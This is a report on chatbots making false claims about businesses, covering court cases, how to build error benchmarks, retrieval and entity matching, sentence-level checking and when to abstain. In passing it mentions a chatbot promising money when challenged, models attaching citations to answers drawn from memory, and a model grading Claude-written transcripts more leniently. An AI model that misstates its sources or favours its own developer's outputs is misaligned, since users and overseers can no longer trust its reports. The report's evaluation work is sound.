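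In January 2024 the judge let Fanning serve legal papers on BNN, a Hong Kong company that had allegedly supplied the article. The judge wanted more information before deciding about Microsoft's US parent, including whether MSN had published the article outside Ireland. These early steps were procedural and did not decide liability. When one company supplies an article and another displays it, a plaintiff may have to do a lot of work before a court considers the false claim itself.

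In Australia, Google's AI search summaries named a newspaper illustrator as the alleged murderer of a three-year-old girl who disappeared in 1970. The illustrator had only drawn the picture for a 2025 Sydney Morning Herald article about the case, and the newspaper had credited the work. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) mentions no lawsuit and reports that Google quickly corrected the error.

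In Australia, a for-profit company can generally sue for defamation only if it has fewer than ten employees and isn't part of a larger group. It must also show that it has suffered or is likely to suffer serious financial loss. Tern Street Bakery, with four employees, could sue over the invented fine if the loss was serious enough. A large solar contractor like Wolf River Electric couldn't sue for defamation and would have to rely on injurious falsehood or another claim.

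A Chinese court has considered the same question of fault in a different situation, where a chatbot gave a user a false answer. In 2025 a man asked a chatbot about a university and got wrong information about its campus. When he challenged the answer, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the operator for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the case, holding that a chatbot can't make a binding promise on the company's behalf. It also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the man had to prove that the company was at fault. He failed, partly because the company had warned users about errors and taken steps to make the chatbot's answers more reliable.

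## How can a developer measure these errors?

No existing test measures how often a chatbot makes false claims about ordinary businesses, but a developer could build one from methods that researchers have already tried. The developer would ask the chatbot about a large sample of businesses and compare each claim in its answers with official records. The same design would work for people on public registers, such as doctors and lawyers.

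### Choosing the businesses

A developer can sample businesses from an official register, which includes obscure firms as well as famous ones. Testing only famous companies would understate the chatbot's error rate. Registers also usually give each firm an identification number, which helps a grader distinguish businesses with the same name. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about Switzerland's commercial register, and its evaluation used these numbers to check companies' identities. Company registers often leave out people who trade under their own names, so the developer should add lists of licensed contractors and inspected food businesses. Some of those lists also record fines and suspensions, which the grader will need to check the chatbot's accusations.

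The developer can then group the businesses by how much people have written about them, for example by counting web pages that mention both the name and the town, and draw a large sample from each group. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, similarly sorted countries into three groups by how often books mention them.

To catch conflation, the sample needs pairs of businesses with similar names, ideally where only one has a bankruptcy or a fine on record. It also needs businesses that were fined, because otherwise a model that denied all wrongdoing by businesses would get a perfect score. For the same reason, Dasu and colleagues included some programming requests that the models could fulfil.

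Answers about invented firms are the easiest to grade, since any specific detail in them is false. *HalluLens* used language models to brainstorm names for businesses and product brands, and assigned the businesses to 90 cities. It reports a "false acceptance rate", the share of questions about nonexistent things on which a model fails to abstain. A developer who copies this method should first search the business register, in case somebody already uses the name.

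People who know the records should help write the answer key. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) presents a case study whose results lacked validity because no experts took part in the early stages of creating the data. A licensing official would know, for example, that a plumber's licence may have expired because the plumber retired, whereas the state revokes a licence for cause.

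### Asking in several ways

The developer should ask about each business in at least three ways:

| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Is Quillfeather Plumbing licensed? |
| Leading | Is Quillfeather Plumbing a scam? |
| False premise | Why did the state revoke Quillfeather Plumbing's licence? |

Dasu and colleagues tested each programming request in only one of ten wordings, so differences between the requests made their comparison of wordings less precise. They estimated that routine phrasing adds 21 percentage points to the hallucination share, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points. Asking about every business in every wording would give a more precise estimate from the same number of questions.

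The developer should ask each question twice, once with web search on and once with it off. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes Google's suite of factuality tests, scores answers from memory separately from answers with search. If the errors appear only with search on, the developer should look for the fault in retrieval. The developer should also save the retrieved pages and the date, because the same search may return different pages a week later.

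Answers also vary between attempts, and a single attempt will usually miss a false claim that appears in 2% of answers. A practical compromise is to ask about most businesses once and about a few hundred 50 times each. The repeated questions show how much the answers vary, and the larger sample gives the overall rate of false claims.

The benchmarking paper argues that hallucination tests should be open, but publishing questions with false premises about real businesses could harm those businesses. A question such as "Why did the state revoke Quillfeather Plumbing's licence?" could turn up in search results and start a rumour. The developer could publish its methods and the questions about invented firms, and show the rest only to outside auditors.

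### Checking one claim at a time

An answer about a business usually contains several claims, and most of them may be true. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits an answer into "atomic facts", which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks them against a reference source. The score is

FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the answers

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind FActScore: the source must leave no room for debate about any fact, it must not contradict itself, and every fact counts equally. Equal weighting is a serious problem for third parties. If an answer makes ten claims about Tern Street Bakery and one is false, it scores 90% whether the false claim is about the founding year or a fine for failing to declare nuts.

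Later methods fixed other weaknesses. SAFE (2024) searches the web for evidence and rewrites vague claims, for example by replacing "it" in "it was fined" with the bakery's name. It also discards claims it classifies as irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the criticism that this removes many claims worth checking. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and uses the surrounding sentences as context. It would skip "a charming bakery" but check "a bakery with two fines".

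These two are still in use. *ElementCheck* (2026) compares its newer method with SAFE, VeriScore, FaStFact and DnDScore. DnDScore focuses on rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone. FaStFact (2025) saves money by searching less when the checking model is confident. That seems risky here, because the model may be confidently wrong about an obscure firm too. But FaStFact also gathers longer stretches of each document instead of short snippets, which would help with errors like the one in the Munich case, where the law firm's article never mentioned the publishers.

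Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the same text gets a different score if a program divides it into a different number of claims, and that the program may change a claim's meaning. Suppose a chatbot correctly writes that "a Tern Street Bakery in another city filed for bankruptcy". If the program shortens this to "Tern Street Bakery filed for bankruptcy", the grader will report an error that the chatbot didn't make.

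Earlier work cited in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found that the verdict also depends on which source the checker receives. For businesses, a dated official record should outrank an ordinary web page. If the city's list includes every fine since 2015 and Tern Street Bakery isn't on it, a claim that the city fined it in 2024 is false. If no record gives the bakery's opening hours, the checker should mark a claim about them as unresolved, not false.

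A grader should also read the whole answer, because true claims can mislead in combination. For example, a chatbot might write that Tern Street Bakery opened in 2011 and that customers of "a bakery of that name" lost their deposits last year. Both statements could be true if two bakeries share the name, but most readers would blame the one that opened in 2011.

If a developer measures only the share of claims that are correct, a model can get a high score by writing very little. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore also counts the supported claims in each answer and rates how helpful the answer is.

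Finally, the grader should record how serious each false claim is and how confidently the chatbot made it. Dasu and colleagues separated hallucinations that came with no warning from those where the model first said the thing might not exist. The two oldest models gave such warnings with 4% of their hallucinations, while the three models that hallucinated least gave them with 29%. "The city may have fined this bakery, but I couldn't confirm it" is still harmful if there was no fine, but it gives the user a reason to check.

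### Checking the grader

Language models do most of this grading because people can't check hundreds of thousands of claims by hand. Grading with models is still expensive. *Embedding Trust* (2025) notes that most methods descended from FActScore need several model calls per answer, and that the cost grows with the answer's length.

The developer has to compare the automated grader with human graders, especially when errors are rare. In Dasu and colleagues' test, the automated grader caught 42 of 45 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 5 of 93 acceptable replies. Those error rates are good enough when about half of the replies are hallucinations. But suppose a grader with the same error rates checks 30,000 answers, 30 of which contain a false accusation. It will flag about 28 of those and about 1,600 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be right. People therefore need to read every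 flagged answer, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many errors the grader misses.

A grader that spots errors well may still classify them poorly. When Dasu and colleagues' grader also had to label how a model hallucinated (for example, with or without a warning), it agreed with people only 67% of the time. The labels for severity and confidence therefore need a separate check.

The grader should preferably come from a different developer. In the Swiss study, GPT-5 both wrote some of the questions and judged the answers, so the paper advises against treating its scores as absolute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rated the same transcripts slightly more leniently (by 0.1 points out of 10) when told that Claude had written them. A developer can easily avoid this bias by not telling the grader which model wrote the answer.

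### From error rates to harm

An error rate doesn't show how much harm the errors do. The expected harm is

*H* = Σ *q* × *p* × *s*

where the sum runs over all businesses, *q* is the number of questions people ask about a business, *p* is the probability that an answer contains a false claim about it, and *s* is the severity, or the average loss from one such answer. In the earlier example of the invented fine, *q* was 1,000 questions a year, *p* was 2% and *s* was $75 (a $150 loss from half the readers), which gives the bakery's loss of $1,500.

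The developer should calculate the loss separately for each kind of false claim. If 30% of the answers also gave the wrong Saturday hours, and each of those answers lost the bakery an average of $10, it would lose another $3,000, twice as much as from the invented fine.

Now suppose a chatbot receives 2 million questions about businesses a day, and one in 1,000 answers contains a false accusation. That makes 2,000 false accusations a day, and they may be very unevenly distributed:

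| Businesses | Questions a day | Answers with a false accusation | False accusations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 1,900,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 100 |
| Little known | 100,000 | 19 in 1,000 | 1,900 |

In this example, a test that covered only well-known companies would miss 95% of the false accusations. A test that drew equal numbers from both groups would overstate the overall rate unless the developer weighted the results by how often people ask about each group.

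Severity is the hardest part to estimate because few businesses can trace their losses to a chatbot's errors. A developer could instead use a rough scale, from a founding date off by a year to an invented crime, and report the number of errors at each level.

### How many answers are enough?

A developer may find no false accusations because the test is too small. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent answers contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so zero errors in *n* answers gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate. Testing 3,000 answers without finding an error shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers if none contains an error, or about 47,000 if one does.

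Even a model that meets the target will often fail this test. If its true error rate is one in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of giving 30,000 answers without a false accusation. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chatbot with 2 million daily questions would still make 200 false accusations a day.

The answers must also be independent, and repeated questions about one business are not. A model that has the right facts about a bakery will probably answer correctly every time. If the developer asks *m* questions about each business, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in answers about the same business, then *n* answers are worth only about

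*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With ten questions per business and a correlation of 0.2, 30,000 answers count as about 10,700, which can show only that the rate is below roughly one in 3,600. Asking about more businesses is therefore better than asking more questions about each one.

The developer must meet this requirement separately for each condition it wants to make a claim about. Three groups of businesses, three wordings and two search settings make 18 combinations, which require 540,000 answers in total. A developer with a smaller budget could focus on the combinations where errors probably do the most harm, such as leading questions about little-known firms with search on. It could also use a cheap program to pick out sentences that allege wrongdoing, and check only those in full.

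### What developers publish

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. The cards from September 2026 include tests for hallucinations, but their hallucination sections give no separate results for named businesses or people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, with information identifying the users removed. It measures whether the new reply contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially error-prone, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

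A test built from users' complaints is more realistic than the one OpenAI reported in October 2025, which used SimpleQA's short factual questions. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so such a test will tend to miss the most convincing false accusations. Someone who finds the bakery closed may report the wrong opening hours, but a parent who believes the invented fine won't report it.

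OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post announcing the model, also gives a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't explain what the benchmark contains. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed Astra's figure to 2% within hours of publishing the post, then changed it back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 200 items, chance could easily explain a change from 4.2% to 2%, but with 2,000 it almost certainly couldn't.

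Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses the public part of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview had a section on false premises. The September card doesn't, although false premises are one of the most likely ways to get a chatbot to accuse a business. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model released the same month, lists hallucinations among the general limitations of such models.

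### Monitoring real conversations

Developers also need to study real conversations, because only these show which businesses people ask about and how they word their questions. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a way to do this before a release. It took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to estimate how many replies in 100,000 showed various kinds of bad behaviour, including fabricated facts. When OpenAI tested the method on an older model, the estimates typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.5.

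OpenAI described the rate of fabricated facts as very low and acknowledged that the grader for this category was less precise. The grader judges the model's written reasoning, so it would probably miss a false claim that the model made without any sign of doubt. To find such errors, the developer would have to compare the model's claims with records, as in the test above.

Privacy limits this kind of monitoring. A question about a doctor or a debt collector may reveal a user's illness or money problems. OpenAI offers some business customers "Zero Data Retention", which means it doesn't keep their conversations, so nobody there can review old answers for errors. It is also testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which it says will strengthen safety monitoring while preserving customers' privacy.

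Removing names from stored conversations protects users, but if it also removes the name of the business, a grader can no longer check what the chatbot wrote about it. A developer could instead check each answer as the chatbot produces it, then keep only the business's registration number, the type of claim and the verdict. Even these records can reveal something about a user if, for example, only three people asked about a village bakery in a month. A common safeguard is to delete such small counts, but that would hide errors about the least-known businesses. Combining the counts for many small businesses would protect users and still give the developer an error rate, although it wouldn't show which businesses the errors were about.

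## How can retrieval be built to get businesses right?

Developers can prevent many of a chatbot's errors about businesses by changing how it handles search results. The system can identify which business the user means, discard passages about other businesses, and check whether the remaining passages answer the question. It can then check each sentence of its draft against the source, and require better sources for accusations. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, and seldom on local businesses, so it is unclear how well the whole sequence would work for questions about, say, a bakery.

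### Finding the right business

Names are a poor way to identify companies. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* checked name matches in Switzerland's commercial register against official company numbers. About 27% of the pairs of entries matched by name belonged to different companies, and name matching missed about 58% of the pairs that belonged to the same company.

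A safer system looks the business up in a register first and uses its registration number, address or web domain from then on. Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, tested this on a year of filings by 10,511 companies to the US securities regulator, asking 20 questions three times each. One version, in which a language model wrote database queries, made six false statements, all of which mixed up people with the same surname. Another version, which found each person's or company's official number before reading any text, made none but used 3.6 times as many tokens. Twenty questions are too few to show that it never makes this mistake.

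When a name fits several businesses, the system can ask the user which one they mean. *EICopilot* (2025) describes a company-search tool that does this before it retrieves any data. Knowing when to ask is harder. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) tested models on questions that were ambiguous, clear, or clear only from the earlier conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 93% of the ambiguous questions, but it also wrongly labelled as ambiguous about half of the questions that the conversation had made clear. GPT-4o missed about half of the ambiguous ones. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task was right 96.6% of the time overall.

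A clarifying question can also be incomplete. When GPT-5.6 Sol asked one after a search, it left out about a third of the possible meanings on average. If the bakery the user means isn't among the options, the user may pick the wrong one.

A chatbot can ask users to clarify what they mean, but too many questions would annoy them. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, sent four chatbots questions about finding estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, asked for clarification in 140 of its 600 replies, for example about which Dublin the user meant. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, found a similar trade-off in 60 test tasks such as emailing a colleague. Ordinary systems acted on the wrong person or item in about a quarter of runs. Systems that had to identify the target first, and ask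 if it was unclear, never acted on the wrong one, but they completed fewer tasks directly.

A chatbot could be quicker to ask which business a user means when a mistake would be serious. If someone in Dublin wants a bakery's opening hours, the chatbot can assume they mean the one nearby. If they ask whether the bakery's owner has a criminal record, it should first confirm which bakery they mean.

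### Discarding passages about other businesses

Many retrieval systems rank passages by how close their meaning is to the question, which favours passages on the right topic even if they are about the wrong company. When Amin asked about the supply-chain risks of the vaccine maker Moderna, the eight closest passages all discussed supply-chain risks but came from other companies, including the chipmaker NVIDIA. The same question had worked when the collection held only one month of filings, so the problem grew with the number of documents.

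Amin expects that searching only passages labelled with Moderna's official number would fix this. But web pages rarely include such numbers, so a chatbot has to compare addresses, phone numbers, domains and owners' names instead.

Language models are good at judging whether two records describe the same entity if the records have enough detail. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. Human analysts had labelled most of the pairs as the same or different. An older rule-based program wrongly merged about 62% of the pairs that were different, while GPT-4o merged about 4%. The test was hard because an earlier filter had removed the obvious mismatches. One pair described two men named Khalid Mehmood on the same Pakistani watchlist, with different ID numbers and fathers.

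Without such details, even a good model can't tell apart two things with the same name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on historical people from the Mongol world. When two people had identical names and the models saw only the names, every model failed every time. Adding details from the sources, such as dates and relatives, resolved nearly all of these cases.

The default for matching records also matters. Smith and colleagues told the models to treat two records as the same unless something conflicted. That rule makes sense for a bank that wants to avoid missing a sanctioned customer, but it is a bad one for a chatbot. A passage about "Tern Street Bakery" that gives no address wouldn't conflict with the record of any bakery by that name, so the chatbot could match it to the wrong one. Before using the passage to support an accusation, the system should open the full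 page and look for a detail that matches, such as the street address.

### Testing whether the passages answer the question

Retrieved passages may be about the right bakery but not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers mostly at Google, proposed a test for this. The retrieved text is sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer to the question. If it describes two bakeries with the same name, it must also contain enough information to tell them apart.

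Before replying, a chatbot can test whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question, because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this correctly for 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Such a test is useful because models tend to answer once they are given documents. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 19% of them when it had some. Much of that drop was desirable, since the documents often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones may answer more cautiously.

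A common mistake is to treat missing information as a "no". In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a user asked how much Green Fields Co. had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. In the same way, a chatbot could declare a plumber unlicensed because three web pages didn't mention a licence. That conclusion would be justified only if the chatbot had checked a complete source, such as a register of every licensed plumber.

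Refusing to answer whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would go too far, because the better models in Joren and colleagues' study still got 35% to 62% of such questions right, from memory, inference or luck. Using both the sufficiency test and the model's own confidence to decide when to answer raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. A 50% chance of being right may be tolerable for a shop's founding year but is far too low for a claim about a fraud conviction.

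### Checking each sentence against its source

A chatbot can check its draft answer before showing it to anyone. This check is still needed when retrieval finds the right document, because models can add claims the document doesn't support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

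An entailment checker is a model that reads a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim follows from the passage. If the passage reads "the city inspected the bakery in March and found no violations", the claim "the bakery passed an inspection in March" should get a high score, and "the city fined the bakery in March" a low one. The system deletes or rewrites any claim that scores below a threshold the developer sets.

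*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a lightweight way to do this. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a much smaller model compares each claim with the document, one section at a time. The small model needs less than a gigabyte of memory.

The checker should check each sentence only against the page it cites. *AtomCite* (2026), a system for checking citations in long documents, can use nearby pages to suggest a better citation, but not as support for a bad one. Under that rule, a checker reading the law firm's article in the Munich case should have rejected the claims about the two publishers, because the article never mentioned them.

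In practice, checkers miss a lot. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability. They used 495 claims that people had labelled, of which 198 were unsupported:

| Checker | Unsupported claims it approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 23% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 14% | $8.93 |
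| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 13% | $10.70 |
| Jev, with Astra for claims Jev was unsure about | 19% | $2.92 |

Jev let through many more unsupported claims than Astra. A developer who compared only their overall accuracy would not notice this, because Jev also wrongly rejected fewer supported claims, so the two scores were almost the same.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, ran a larger test with 29,320 claims. Two fast, cheap checkers each approved about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. If a chatbot drafted 1,000 sentences about businesses and 50 were unsupported, such a checker would catch about 34 of the 50. It would also flag about 105 supported sentences, so deleting everything it flagged would remove about three supported sentences for every unsupported one.

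It is better to send a flagged sentence back to the model with the evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a model corrected all 33 of its unsupported claims after it received evidence against them. In a separate experiment with 64 cases, automatic checking reduced errors by ten without making any correct answer wrong.

Combining checkers improves overall accuracy only a little. Hobbs and Hinson's product uses three checkers and counts evidence against a claim only if two agree. It scored about two percentage points higher than either cheap checker alone, and about the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard. Requiring agreement means that fewer true sentences are wrongly rejected, but more false ones get through.

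For accusations, a developer could reverse the rule and withhold a sentence if any checker flags it. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. Both flagged the same 8.7% of claims as unsupported, while at least one flagged 31.1%. Withholding almost a third of all claims would ruin most answers, but a chatbot could apply this rule only to accusations.

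The same approach would keep costs down. If a chatbot answered 2 million questions about businesses a day and made five claims in each answer, checking all 10 million claims would cost about $89,000 a day with Astra and under $500 with Jev. If one claim in 100 alleges wrongdoing, using Astra only for those would cost about $900 a day. Do Rosario and Atef found that sending Astra the claims for which Jev's confidence was lowest worked no better than sending it a random selection of the same size. A developer therefore probably loses little by choosing claims by severity instead.

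Checking claims also takes time. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that its own checkers took 34 to 38 seconds on long documents with long claims, compared with about 50 seconds for leading commercial models. Few people would wait that long for a search result. Short passages take less time, and a chatbot could show the bakery's address immediately while it checks whether the city fined the business.

### Stronger sources for more serious claims

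A sentence can match its source perfectly even if the source is an anonymous post. A developer can deal with this by setting a minimum standard of evidence for each kind of claim, for example:

| Claim | Minimum source |
|---|---|
| Opening hours or prices | The business's own website or a recent listing |
| Customers complain about something | Several reviews, which the answer describes as reviews |
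| The business is bankrupt | An official insolvency notice |
| The business broke the law | A court record or regulator's notice that identifies the business |

The Munich court drew a similar line between reviews and facts, partly because, as PPC Land reports, review sites don't verify what people post.

An official source can't support an accusation against a business if the source is about someone else. Wolf River Electric says Google cited the attorney general's announcement against it, but that announcement was about someone else. The system must therefore check that the document itself names the accused business, preferably with its address or registration number.

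Banks already screen customers for bad news, and some of their methods could be useful here. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system that searches for a person's name and reads the top ten results. It gives separate scores for whether a page is about that person, how negative it is and how risky the alleged activity is, then produces an overall risk score between 0 and 1. The overall score averaged below 0.03 for prominent computer scientists and between 0.73 and 0.86 for people under US sanctions.

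People on financial regulators' watchlists averaged only about 0.17, although regulators had warned about them, fined them or otherwise acted against them. Some of those cases may have been minor, but the top ten search results may also have missed the official record. To check whether a regulator has fined a business, a chatbot should search the regulator's database directly. The system's identity question covers only whether a page describes a person with the right name, so a page about a different person with the same name would also pass.

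Strict source rules that made a chatbot wait for a conviction would leave customers unprotected, because newspapers often expose a fraud long before any court rules on it. One compromise is for the chatbot to report such an article with its date and publisher, say that it contains an allegation, and search for how the case ended. No published study seems to have measured how many false accusations these rules would prevent or how many true warnings they would suppress.

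### When the best source is the business itself

Tern Street Bakery knows its own opening hours better than anyone and has good reason to publish them correctly, but it has much less reason to publicize any fine it receives. A chatbot that relied only on firms' own websites would make dishonest firms appear to have clean records.

The problem could affect many answers, because about 45% of the citations in Żatuchin's study led to pages owned by firms. The answers were for people looking to hire someone, who need to know about a broker's licence as well as their phone number.

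A reasonable rule is to trust a business about things it decides, such as its hours, prices and menu, and to look elsewhere for things others decide, such as licences, fines and inspection results. If the business disputes an accusation, the chatbot can report that the business denies it. The system also needs to confirm that the website belongs to the business, since fraudsters publish fake customer-service pages.

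### A false fraud claim, step by step

Suppose a customer asks whether the owner of Tern Street Bakery has ever committed fraud, and whether the shop is open on Saturdays. The search finds a passage from a news article: "A court convicted the owner of Tern Street Bakery of selling worthless gift cards." The article is about a bakery of the same name in another city, but the passage doesn't mention the city. The search also finds the right bakery's website, which still shows last winter's hours, when the shop was closed on Saturdays.

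The chatbot drafts an answer with two false claims:

| Check | "A court convicted the owner of fraud" | "The bakery is closed on Saturdays" |
|---|---|---|
| Which bakery does the customer mean? | The system picks the right one from the customer's location | The same |
| Is the passage about that bakery? | Passes, because nothing in it conflicts | Passes, because the web domain matches |
| Does it contain an answer? | Passes | Passes |
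| Does it support the sentence? | Passes | Passes |
| Is the source strong enough? | **Stopped**, because no court record identifies this bakery's owner | Passes, because the bakery's own website is the preferred source |

If the system had required a matching address in the second check, it would have stopped the fraud claim. The entailment checker did not catch it because the passage did support the sentence.

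The customer gets the wrong Saturday hours, an error that cost the bakery more than the invented fine did in the earlier estimate. Comparing the website with a recent listing might show that the hours conflict, but the quickest fix is for the bakery to update its website.

### What better retrieval can't fix

All these checks compare one text with another, so they can't reliably detect a false source. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a document as sufficient even if its answer is wrong. If a rival posts a dozen fake reviews about double charges, a chatbot that follows every rule above could still report that customers complain of double charges.

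Retrieval also can't find what nobody has published, and searching more doesn't necessarily help. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports written by 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the facts in the reports often didn't match those pages. Accuracy fell as the models searched more.

Finally, a model may ignore the passages it retrieves. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced the answer in every retrieved passage with a different one to test whether models answered from the passages or from memory. Some answers still came from memory, and the models attached citations to them anyway. Entailment checkers identified these answers no better than chance. For one model, they gave higher average scores to claims from memory than to claims from the passages.

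A much simpler test, checking whether the cited passage contains the stated answer, would have worked better. For that model, the passage contained the answer in none of the 35 cases where the answer came from memory, but in 96.5% of the others. A developer can therefore have ordinary software look for each date, amount and phone number in the cited passage. This would expose an invented $5,000 fine, but not a false claim such as "the bakery cheats its customers", which contains no figure to look for.

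## When should a chatbot decline to answer about a business?

Sometimes an answer about a business is still doubtful after a chatbot has searched and checked its sources. Whether the chatbot should answer anyway depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do, including to the business.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a correct answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one costs the user *u* and the third party *t*, and abstaining is worth nothing. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, then giving it is worth, on average,

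*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × (*u* + *t*)

This is above zero when

*p* > (*u* + *t*) / (*b* + *u* + *t*)

If *b* and *u* are both 1 and the developer ignores harm to the business, the chatbot should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the developer also counts a harm of 18 to the business from each wrong answer, the threshold rises to 95%. Between these two thresholds, answering helps the user but does more harm than good overall. At 80%, for example, the user gains 0.6 on average and the business loses 3.6.

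The earlier estimates for Tern Street Bakery put its average loss at $75 for each answer with the invented fine and $10 for each answer with the wrong Saturday hours. With some made-up values for the user, the thresholds are:

| Claim | *b* | *u* | *t* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery opened in 2011 | $1 | $1 | $0 | 50% |
| It is closed on Saturdays | $5 | $5 | $10 | 75% |
| The city fined it over nut labels | $5 | $5 | $75 | 94% |

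The formula can also give a very low threshold. If a true warning about nuts were worth $500 to the parent, the last threshold would drop to 14%. The chatbot could then tell people about a fine that probably never happened, which would be unfair to the business. This happens because the formula allows only two options, stating the claim or abstaining. Advising the parent to ask the staff about nuts would protect the child about as well without accusing anyone.

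Developers can build the same trade-off into a test. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, a wrong answer to a question with a 95% confidence target loses 19 points, the same as *u* + *t* in the first example. They consider penalties based on real harm ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the product and the users. They would accept even arbitrary targets, as long as each question states its own. But a rough severity scale like the one suggested for tests would be enough for a developer, without an exact figure for every business.

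### How can a model tell that it might be wrong?

The rule works only if the system can estimate *p*. A model's estimates are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that models asked for a percentage mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. Later training can also worsen a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

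Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, as DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai did not. Software first groups answers that mean the same thing, then calculates their semantic entropy:

entropy = −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*

where *qᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If nine of ten answers give the same founding year for Quillfeather Plumbing, the entropy is about 0.5. If the ten answers are spread evenly over five years, it is 2.3, and the model is probably guessing.

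Agreement among a model's repeated answers can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors, but that wrong answers don't always come from random guessing. If the training data taught a model to confuse the solvent Tern Street Bakery with a bankrupt bakery of the same name, the model might report the bankruptcy every time it is asked.

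Another method takes less computation because it uses the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. *CalibraRL* (2026) averages them over every token in the answer, which requires no extra samples. But the average can stay high even when one detail is doubtful. If a sentence about a $5,000 fine has 12 tokens, and the model gives the amount a probability of 20% and every other token 95%, the average is still 89%.

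*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) examines only the part of the text that contains the answer. It measures success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. Results ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, and the method worked even for a very small model.

A signal of this quality catches many errors but is too weak for a 95% threshold. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.80, the model would have to withhold about 87% of its correct answers for 95% of the remaining answers to be correct. With an AUROC of 0.86, it would still have to withhold about 65%. A chatbot therefore needs evidence such as a court record before making a claim as serious as fraud,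 because its confidence in what it remembers isn't reliable enough.

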